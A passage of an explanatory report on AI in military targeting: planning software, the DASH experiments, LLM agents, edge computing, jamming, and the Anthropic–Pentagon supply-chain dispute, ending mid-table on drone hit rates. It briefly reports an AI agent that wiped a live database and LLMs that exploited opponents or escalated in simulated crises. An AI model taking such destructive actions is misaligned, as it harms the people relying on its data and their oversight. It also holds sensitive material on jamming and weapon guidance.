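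Models built on past behaviour have a standing weakness. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, says that a targeting model trained on historical information will be biased towards it. An enemy can also deliberately shape the data a model learns from. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a former Finnish naval officer, describes an old trick in which a force gradually increases its jamming of radars. The defenders raise their detection thresholds to cope with the noise, which lets attacking aircraft get closer before they are detected. Vasankari suggests that a force could mislead machine learning in a similar way, by publishing false doctrine or changing its camouflage and routine activity.

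### Generating and ranking courses of action

To produce a course of action, planners or software combine the available weapons, routes and timings, discard combinations that break a rule or exceed a range, and score the rest. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers wrote the rules for such decision-support systems by hand in the 1970s, whereas developers now increasingly train the systems on data. The Maven Smart System does a small version of this task. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a user selecting a target that the software has detected and comparing nearby weapons by limits such as time to strike.

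The ranking depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose a truck-mounted launcher has just fired. An armed aircraft is four minutes away and has a 70% chance of hitting the truck if it is still there. A missile would take nine minutes and have a 90% chance under the same condition.

| Forecast | Aircraft | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Crew needs about half an hour to leave | 100% × 70% = 70% | 100% × 90% = 90% |
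| Crew probably leaves after about six minutes | 90% × 70% = 63% | 10% × 90% = 9% |

Software using the planners' assumption from 1991 would rank the missile first, and nine times out of ten the missile would land on empty ground. Checking the multiplication would not reveal the error, because the error is in the assumption.

Real plans involve far more than two options. Ten units with five choices each give almost ten million combinations, even without counting the enemy's choices. Vasankari uses the mathematical term for this growth, the curse of dimensionality. No staff or computer can examine every combination of a large plan, so developers look for shortcuts. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly fights simulated battles and keeps what scores well. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) found that training with reinforcement learning alone took prohibitively long, and reports promising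 results from adding imitation learning, in which the software copies examples of good play.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can write a plan from a written order in seconds, but it may invent facts or misjudge what an action will do. *IFPV* (2026) tries to catch such errors by dividing the planning among several LLM-based programs and then testing the plan in a simulation against an opponent. Compared with a single LLM that planned in one step, this raised mission success by 19.4% and cut the average cost by 41.7%. These gains were measured in simulation, and an unrealistic simulator could pass a plan that would fail in practice.

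Developers also have to choose what counts as success. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that software that maximises enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition, in which armies took heavy losses for indecisive gains.

A plan can also go wrong before anyone has proposed an option. If a staff summary changed "crews may need half an hour" to "crews need half an hour", for example, the timings based on it would be unreliable. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests LLMs on mission analysis, the stage at which an American joint staff works out what its orders require. The model gets a long packet of documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Sound briefings can look quite different, so the evaluators check each one for the conclusions that a good plan needs.

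The US Army is testing its own LLM planner, COA-GPT, which it took to an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The Army aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says a major difficulty is conveying intent clearly to machines when many soldiers and systems are involved. COA-GPT therefore lets leaders sketch on a shared map as well as type. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the deliberate planning of a day's air sorties still follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline, and suggests that decision-support software would be a reason to revisit it.

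### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public comparison of human and machine planning comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Software companies get about two weeks in Las Vegas to write a tool for one part of command and control. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks, then use the tools in simulated fights. In the first round, in 2025, they played one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force claimed that they worked seven times as fast with the software, without making more mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since they had just worked through a similar scenario.

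| Round | Task | People with usual methods | With AI tools | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | About 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
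| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and generate courses of action | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figure |

The speed claims for DASH 2 vary widely and are not much use unless the reader knows what each one measures. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times as fast per option, and 120 times as fast when counting the time to deliver a whole set of options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the effort, put it at sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

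Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% were unworkable, about 90 of the solutions to each problem were bad. A battle manager who spent thirty seconds checking each solution would need two and a half hours per problem. People would probably look only at the few options the software ranked highest, so the most useful figure would be the share of those that were workable, but the Air Force has published only overall shares.

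The mistakes were also hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, said that some plans proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. He concluded that people would have to check the results for the foreseeable future. Ohlund was more positive. He said that the software's error rate was about the same as the humans', and that a single fix would have raised one tool's share of workable options from about 70% to more than 90%. The two officers don't necessarily disagree, because people working under time pressure made many mistakes too.

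Seven teams took part in DASH 3, six from companies and one from the Air Force, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that the best tool's options were 97% viable and tactically valid, against 48% for people's. Ohlund's staff saw no hallucinations (invented facts).

Several features of the test favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One of the operators was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about twenty pages, but the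 people forgot parts of it. The company behind the 97% tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted all the written guidance into a form its software could use. The comparison also sets the best of seven tools against typical human performance, and the official account gives no scores for the other six. The Air Force, which runs the programme and hopes to buy such tools, judged the options itself.

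The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, although clouds had caused the best-documented error in DASH 2. Staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The rise from 70% to 97% is therefore weak evidence that developers had solved the problem with clouds. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of thirteen steps towards a plan that a force could execute.

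Even with those reservations, the result matters because battle managers in a war would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, and software that keeps every page of a briefing available would be valuable. The crew of the standard launcher is gone after six minutes, so a plan that takes nineteen minutes arrives thirteen minutes too late, while one that takes a minute leaves five for everything else.

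In May 2026, in a follow-up called MASH, the Air Force chained three tools from different companies, feeding the output of each into the next. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could do five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared before the data analysis was finished. Chaining saves time but compounds errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and they err independently, all three are right only 73% of the time.

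In another DASH round in July 2026, teams had to automate recommendations for dealing with targets as well as courses of action. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during play and posed problems with no perfect answer. This is closer to real command than matching weapons to targets, and harder to score. The official account gives no figures for speed or for the share of workable options.

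### What agents add

An LLM-based agent has a wider job than the DASH tools, each of which did a defined one. It combines an LLM with memory and tools such as databases, search and sensor controls. Given an instruction, it plans steps, uses a tool, checks the result and repeats until it reaches the goal.

Davidovic explains that agents can work without the fixed data formats and preprogrammed goals that older fusion software needs. A commander could tell an agent in plain English that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent could search all the camera feeds for a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing and send another sensor to look if the images were poor. It could also read reports that nobody had put into a standard form. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message mentions fuel for a different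 number of trucks, an agent can treat the mismatch as a clue instead of averaging it away. If told to maintain air superiority over a sector, it could split the goal into searching, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, then reorder those tasks when a new aircraft appeared.

It is unclear how much of this is in service. For example, Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, has an LLM-based agent at its core.

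The same abilities bring new kinds of error. An agent that splits a goal into tasks also interprets the goal, and may do so in a way the commander didn't intend. An agent that chooses where to point sensors can keep collecting evidence about the first truck it suspected while the real launcher drives off unobserved. An agent whose memory changes may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, who can't easily tell whether the agent had extra information or made a mistake. Davidovic argues that this leaves human judgement ineffective wherever such agents fuse the data.

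In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The contractors include the software company Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, and a smaller firm, Lumbra. The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But the agents strongly influence which targets a commander considers, and Wood and colleagues list the framing of options as one way decision support can distort a choice. The department promises rigorous testing, but its announcement includes no results.

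Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several doubts about these tools. Vishal Sikka, a former executive at the software company SAP, argues that an LLM does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces and so must fail on sufficiently complex tasks. This objection is weaker for an agent, which can pass a hard calculation to a route planner or a simulator. The practical worries are more persuasive. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, cites a firm whose agent wiped a live database and says the danger is a confident agent that nobody supervises. A defence intelligence official says that many Pentagon offices now build their own agents and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

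Wargames give some evidence of how well LLMs make decisions. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an LLM-based agent played 16 scenarios against two demonstration opponents. It won about 63% of its games against one and 19% against the other, and in six scenarios it never beat the stronger one. These results date from mid-2025, and current models may do much better. The uneven results still suggest that one scenario is not enough to judge a planner.

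An LLM's advice may also depend on its supplier. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, describes an earlier tournament in which LLMs chose nearly 32,000 times whether to cooperate or betray. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous. The new study found striking parallels in later models. It also cites a 2024 experiment simulating a US-China crisis, in which LLMs were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and changed their choices with the wording of the scenario. Many such experiments involve only one decision, so they can't show how a model behaves after the other side responds. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) therefore has models play several rounds with the same briefings and options as human players.

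### The argument for analytic superiority

Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, argue that the quality and use of models now decide military advantage. They call this analytic superiority, which means collecting and processing data, building models from it and getting them into working military systems, while preventing the enemy from doing the same. They value a good-enough model in use over a better one in a laboratory, and they criticise the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy for chasing the most powerful models.

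Grossman and Goldman's strongest example comes from Ukraine. Russian jamming cut the radio link between drones and their pilots, so Ukrainian developers added software that locks onto a patch of pixels in the camera image. The pilot marks a tank from outside the jammed area. In each later frame, the software scores how likely every patch is to be the marked one and steers the drone towards the best match. The technique dates from the 1970s, but Ukraine put it into large numbers of cheap drones. Grossman and Goldman also cite an American system used in Iraq in 2007. It processed intercepts, satellite images and raid reports inside the country and cut the time to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or minutes.

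In the main reply, Vasankari argues that armed forces produce huge amounts of data but keep little that is useful for training. Secrecy splits the data among separate networks, and many systems are not connected to the internet. Staff often use sensor data once and discard it, or store the analysts' conclusion without the raw recording, so nobody can check it later. Hospitals and patients usually want medical records to be accurate, but in war the other side tries to make the data misleading. Grossman and Goldman concede much of this when they call the lack of good data a "fundamental limitation" in fields such as warfighting.

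That limitation matters more for some tasks than for others. Developers of pixel-lock software get a clear result from each observed attack, because the drone either hits the tank or misses it, and they can improve the software within weeks. Developers of a model that proposes courses of action get far less feedback. Commanders carry out one plan and never learn how the others would have done, and by the next battle the enemy has changed. The case for analytic superiority is therefore much stronger for tracking and steering than for planning.

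Even the steering advantage was short-lived. In 2025 Russia regained the lead by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. Grossman and Goldman count the cables as better analytic infrastructure, but a definition that broad makes the theory hard to disprove. A simpler reading is that Russia countered its opponent's better model by improving the communication link to its own drones.

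## Compute and communications: where the processing happens

Software that plans a strike in under a minute is no help if the image of the launcher takes ten minutes to arrive. A force can process an image on the drone that took it, at a nearby command post or in a data centre on another continent. That choice affects how soon the result arrives and what an enemy would have to attack to stop it arriving.

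### On the drone, at a nearby post or in a data centre

Edge computing means processing data on or near the sensor or weapon. The alternative is cloud computing, which processes data in large data centres that many users share over a network.

| Place | What it can run | Delay | Power and weight | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the drone | A small detector, trained beforehand | Almost none, even without a link | Both shorten the flight | The enemy may capture the drone and the software on it |
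| Nearby command post | Larger models that combine several drones' detections | A short radio link | A generator, fuel and a vehicle | Heat and radio signals, within range of enemy weapons |
| Distant data centre | The largest models, training and years of records | Long links, often by satellite | No burden on the troops | A fixed building, useless to troops who lose the link |

The main drawback of processing data on a drone is shorter flying time. Suppose a small drone needs 200 watts to stay in the air and its battery lasts an hour. Adding a 20-watt processor shortens the flight to about 55 minutes, and the processor's weight shortens it a little more. Sending the raw video elsewhere by radio also uses power. Watling (2023), in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, finds that links with high capacity and little delay drain too much power for most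 front-line units.

A command post can run bigger computers, but long-range weapons can reach it. Watling, writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, concludes that concentrating analysts at higher headquarters is an unacceptable risk. Spreading them out protects them, but the smaller teams then have to automate much of their work and rely more on the network to cooperate.

*Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence and the Edge Continuum for Joint All-Domain Dominance* (Cartwright and Kandasamy, 2023) proposes using all of these places together, in four tiers of computers from the sensor up to the Pentagon's central data centres. Each tier handles what it can and passes harder problems up. In the launcher case, a drone's detector would ignore ordinary lorries and send anything unfamiliar to a computer in a vehicle, which would compare it with other sensors' detections. A command post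 would add context and put the question to a person. The data centre would store the recordings and train the next version of the detector.

The scheme needs little bandwidth, but a detector can pass on only what it detects, a weakness the memo doesn't discuss. If it misclassifies a camouflaged launcher as a patch of trees, the larger models above it never receive the image. Kandasamy also heads an AI company, Latent AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

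Troops at the edge also have to use older or weaker models. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a researcher at the Army Cyber Institute, writes for the Modern War Institute that the abilities of the best models reach consumer-grade hardware within about twelve months. A computer in a vehicle might therefore run the equivalent of last year's best model, or an older one if testing is slow. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate new commercial models within thirty days of release. Running an older model probably matters less for spotting trucks, which a small specialised network can do, than for planning.

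### Delay and bandwidth

A link can be slow because the signal has far to travel or because the link carries few bits per second. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Officials Debate Proper Parameters for Satellite Communications Latency Delays* puts geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the equator, at an altitude of about 35,700 km, and low-orbit satellites at about 1,000 km. At 300,000 km a second, a signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, and 0.007 seconds for a low-orbit one. The CSIS paper on battle networks gives similar figures of about 0.25 and 0.01 seconds.

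Satellite delay matters to a pilot steering a drone by video, but not to a commander who has six minutes to approve a strike. Through a geostationary satellite, the picture arrives a quarter of a second late and the pilot's correction takes another quarter of a second to reach the drone. A drone flying at 30 metres a second moves 15 metres in that time, compared with about 60 centimetres when the link runs through a satellite in low orbit.

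For most other work, capacity is the tighter limit. A 10-megabyte image holds 80 million bits, so a radio that carries 100,000 bits a second needs 800 seconds, or more than thirteen minutes, to send it. If a drone took the picture at the moment of launch, the standard crew would have been gone for seven minutes by the time the picture arrived. Cartwright and Kandasamy note that an aircraft's sensors and equipment can gather up to a terabyte of data during a flight. Sending a terabyte would take eighteen days over a link of 5 megabits a second (Mbit/s), which is roughly what one video stream needs.

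If 100 drones each send video at 5 Mbit/s, they need 500 Mbit/s in total. If each drone processes its own video and sends only ten one-kilobyte detections a second, it needs 0.08 Mbit/s, and all 100 need 8 Mbit/s. This edge processing cuts the traffic by a factor of more than 60, which may determine whether the force can use 100 drones.

This saving means that nobody downstream can check the image. In the earlier example of 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, only 15% of a single detector's alarms were correct. A headquarters that receives only "launcher, 0.83" and a position can't tell the correct alarms from the false ones. Nor can it find launchers the detector missed or answer new questions, such as whether a truck had a second vehicle with it. Developers also lose the images they need to retrain the detector after the enemy changes its camouflage.

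A force can recover some of this with little extra bandwidth. If each drone also sends one 50-kilobyte picture every ten seconds, cropped around a new detection, the total rises from 8 to 12 Mbit/s, and a person can look at a suspected launcher before anyone attacks it. The drone can also store the full video. Ten hours at 5 Mbit/s take up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, but the recording is lost if the drone is shot down or was built for a one-way flight.

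### Why the systems fail to connect

Network capacity doesn't help if the receiving computer can't read the message. For most of their history, American weapons programmes put each system's own performance ahead of its ability to exchange data with others, and the services ended up with different radios and data formats. Engineers would have to build and maintain 190 translators to link every pair of twenty systems, but only twenty if each system translated to and from a common format. Systems that share a format may still define terms differently. "Hostile vehicle" may mean a confirmed enemy in one database and a suspected one in another.

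Where systems are not connected, people transfer data between them by hand. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes "swivel chair" analysis, in which analysts read data from several screens and type it into another system. If that takes 90 seconds each time and a report has to cross three systems, retyping uses up four and a half of the launcher's six minutes. It can also introduce errors in the coordinates.

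CJADC2, or Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's programme to fix this. It began in 2019 as JADC2, and the department added "combined" in 2023 to include allies. Officials first described the aim as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now see that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. CJADC2 isn't a single system for the Pentagon to buy, and the department has described it in several ways. An October 2024 document finally listed twelve functions that CJADC2 systems should perform.

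The audit found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress, although it had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 for the 2025 fiscal year. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each running their own project, and many lessons from one service's experiments didn't reach the others. Officials also often classified data so strictly that they couldn't share it, even where a working link existed. Nobody the auditors spoke to knew of an office working on this problem, and CJADC2's leaders said it was outside their remit. The Pentagon fully accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third.

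More recent evidence covers only the Army. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examines Next Generation Command and Control, a new battlefield network. The Army had identified about $3.3 billion in costs for the network through fiscal year 2026. It hopes to equip eleven divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but has no detailed schedule of which units will get the network when and no estimate of its lifetime cost.

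The network has made some progress. In a test in January and February 2026, the Army combined data from other services and foreign partners, and its evaluators judged the links "resilient and effective" but added that the test had not pushed them to full capacity. A network is under the most strain when everyone transmits at once while the enemy is jamming, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform in a war. The Army planned to simulate broken and degraded links in later tests.

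Watling questions whether a force should want one network for everything. Neighbouring units need small, reliable messages about who is where, which they can pass from radio to radio. Crews directing fire need video and target data quickly, so software has to decide whose data goes first. Headquarters can send orders and collect reports by satellite, and short delays rarely matter. Watling would keep the three networks separate but give them common data standards, so that a position reported on one can move to another. This goal is more modest than the one in the Pentagon's original slogan, and easier to test.

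### Jamming, outages and strikes on data centres

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a receiver is using. It is often closer to the receiver than the friendly transmitter is, and a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels. If a friendly drone is 40 km from a receiver and a jammer of equal power is 10 km away, the jammer's signal arrives 16 times as strong. Directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies reduce the jammer's advantage but seldom remove it.

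Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, showed in 1948 how noise limits a link:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the most bits per second the link can carry without error, B is the width of the radio channel in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. The table applies the formula to a 10-megahertz channel and the drones from the bandwidth example. Real radios achieve somewhat lower rates.

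| Signal divided by noise | Most the link can carry | Drones that can send video | Drones that can send detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (no jamming) | 50 Mbit/s | 10 | 625 |
| 3 | 20 Mbit/s | 4 | 250 |
| 1 | 10 Mbit/s | 2 | 125 |
| 1/16 (the jammer above) | 0.9 Mbit/s | 0 | 10 |

Jamming that stops all video can still let a few short messages through, so a drone that processes its own images stays useful for longer. Watling expects constant disruption and wants networks to degrade gradually and predictably under it. This requires deciding beforehand which drones keep transmitting. The pixel-lock software in Ukrainian drones needs no link at all in the last part of the flight.

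Another defence is to have several communication routes. The U.S. Army used to rely on equipment that could reach only geostationary satellites, but is adding terminals that can also reach satellites in low and medium orbits. An enemy then has more links to jam and a harder time telling which ones matter, especially if military signals look like the commercial traffic around them.

Ukraine has lost satellite service without jamming. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the Russian invasion, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network, which the Ukrainian military used. The satellite was undamaged. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's network of thousands of low-orbit satellites, which failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. SpaceX attributed the outage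 to a fault in its own software, on which all the satellites depended. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that the service was down along the entire front and that some missions went ahead without video.

Data centres can also fail together, and an enemy can find them on a map. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones reportedly damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Distance from the front protects data centres less than it used to. The damage may not have interrupted any military work, since cloud companies can copy data and programs to other sites. But customers have to arrange those copies in advance, and a country that requires its data to stay within its borders may have few other sites to use.

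Chinese military writers have developed a doctrine for attacks of this kind. They describe modern war as "systems confrontation", a contest between whole networks of sensors, command posts and weapons. In a 2018 study for the RAND Corporation, Jeffrey Engstrom found four kinds of target in their texts. The first is the flow of information inside the opponent's system, which an attacker can disrupt by jamming or breaking data links. The second is the system's essential functions, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower, and the third is the way its parts fit together. The fourth is its timing, since an attacker who slows the opponent's cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation may not need to destroy much.

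That cycle closely resembles the kill chain, and the doctrine treats an opponent's dependence on it as a weakness. Doctrine shows what an army intends to do but doesn't prove it can. Still, it suggests American planners should not expect their links to work as well in a war with China as they do in exercises.

### When the supplier sets conditions

The owner of a link can also refuse to provide it. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, turned down a request to switch on Starlink around Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because he believed it would make SpaceX complicit in a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. The Pentagon raised a similar worry about AI models in 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

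American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly observe how the Pentagon used the model.

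On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove the company's products.

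Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws with different definitions of the risk. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished it for public criticism and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that, by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth had treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

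The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a view closer to Thayer's on 25 September, when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models that never change. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

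The two courts are closer on the technical question than their rulings suggest. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's own machines, a supplier with no access to it can't switch it off the way SpaceX could switch off Starlink. But the supplier decides how the next version behaves, and a force that wants new models within thirty days of release will soon need that version. Every company that trains its own models has this control, so replacing Anthropic only moves the dependence to another supplier. Keeping two suppliers' models in service would reduce the dependence, but the Pentagon would have to test and connect both.

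Whether the designation was proportionate is a separate question. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that a department that didn't trust the model could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's argument is hard to answer for the Pentagon's own purchases, but it is weaker for contractors, who may build Claude into products that the Pentagon then buys.

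In practice, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts. MeriTalk reported in April, when earlier rulings had split the same way, that defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. It also reported that other government agencies could keep working with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided, and the designation remained in force.

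## Actuation: weapons, platforms and stocks

With a good model and a working link, a strike order can reach a weapons crew within seconds. The crew then needs a free aircraft or launcher within range and a weapon accurate enough to hit a target that may be moving. The weapon also needs time to fly to the target, and the crew needs more weapons in stock to strike further targets.

### Range, flight time and free platforms

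The Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from American ships and submarines, has a range of about 1,000 miles (1,600 km), according to *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026). At roughly 880 km/h, it takes nearly two hours to fly that far. The standard launcher, the target here, is in the open for only 36 minutes, in which a Tomahawk covers about 530 km. If the force first detects the launcher by the flash of its launch, six minutes remain, in which the missile can cover 88 km. If analysis and approval take four of those minutes, the missile can reach the launcher only from within 29 km.

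An aircraft already circling nearby avoids most of the flight time, but it can't stay there for long. If it can circle for four hours and then needs eight hours to fly home, refuel, be repaired and return, the force needs three aircraft to keep one overhead. The one overhead may also be busy with another target when the launcher appears.

Small drones have similar delays. In 2024 and 2025 Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching the drone's video through goggles. Jajcay (2025) reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that his team took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions. A trained mortar crew needed less than five. His team sometimes had a drone ready but waited half an hour for a free radio frequency.

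If a truck is moving at 50 km/h, a bomb that falls for 30 seconds towards fixed coordinates lands more than 400 metres behind it. To hit the truck, the bomb needs either updated coordinates as it falls or its own sensor.

### Jamming and looking again

Actuation includes non-destructive actions such as jamming, which changes what an enemy weapon can do. A jammer runs on electricity, so it can be used again immediately without depleting a stock of missiles. Its main drawback is that it also affects its own side. Ukrainian jamming grounded Jajcay's drones for hours at a time, and about 3% of his team's sorties failed because nobody had warned them that a friendly jammer was on.

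The enemy can also adapt to jamming. Russia fits ordinary bombs with wings and satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams. The Russian receivers use antennas with several elements and combine the elements' signals so that noise from a jammer's direction cancels out. An antenna with N elements can usually cancel up to N − 1 jammers. Russia had begun replacing four-element antennas with eight-element ones by March 2024 and was fitting twelve-element ones by April 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence says a sixteen-element version is now in mass production.

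Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) describes how journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty used satellite images to check whether the bombs had become more accurate. In one area near Pokrovsk in June 2025, they counted 704 craters, of which 285 were outside open fields. That was 1.3 times the number expected if the bombs had fallen at random, which was about 218. On another part of the front, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5 from May to July 2026. It fell slightly over those months, perhaps because Ukrainian jammers were catching up. The journalists didn't know where the Russians had aimed, and the two areas may have held different kinds of target, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

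Moving a sensor to take a second look is also an action, and it can save a lot of ammunition. In the earlier example of 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, a force that fired at every alarm from one detector would use 118 missiles to hit at most 18 launchers. If it first sent a drone with an independent sensor to check each alarm, it would fire 17 missiles and hit up to 16 launchers, provided the launchers stayed put for the second look.

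Checking the target again after a strike can also prevent waste. The vast majority of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. Better software hasn't solved this yet. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) cites a Ukrainian pilot who said that the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing, can identify targets by itself but can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed.

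### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance steers a weapon in the last part of its flight. An early form, the pixel-lock software in Ukrainian drones, takes over when jamming or a hill cuts the link to the operator. The software tracks a marked patch of pixels, which is a weakness because the patch changes when a truck drives into shadow. Newer versions recognise the object itself, according to Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells vision modules for about $70 each, in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

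Long-range drones lose the link much earlier. They work out where they are by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). For the final approach, the onboard computer takes over from manual guidance.

In an early 2025 interview published in Schneider's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, said that terminal guidance worked over the last 100 to 300 metres and increasingly, in some cases, over 2 km. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 2 km in 72 seconds. If the link fails just after the pilot marks a target 2 km away, the pilot cannot call off the attack during those 72 seconds, even if another vehicle drives into view.

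### How often drones hit

Joshi also said that elite pilots had told him they could hit their targets 70 to 75% of the time, while average pilots managed perhaps 15 to 20%. The guided systems he was seeing from developers hit more than 80% of the time, after about 30 minutes of training. These are estimates from an interview, and the highest is for products that their makers want to sell. If they are right, the savings are large. The table assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently.

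| Case | Hit rate | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot (Joshi) | 15–20% | 5–7 | 14–19 |
| Jajcay's team, counted | 43% | 2.3 | 6 |
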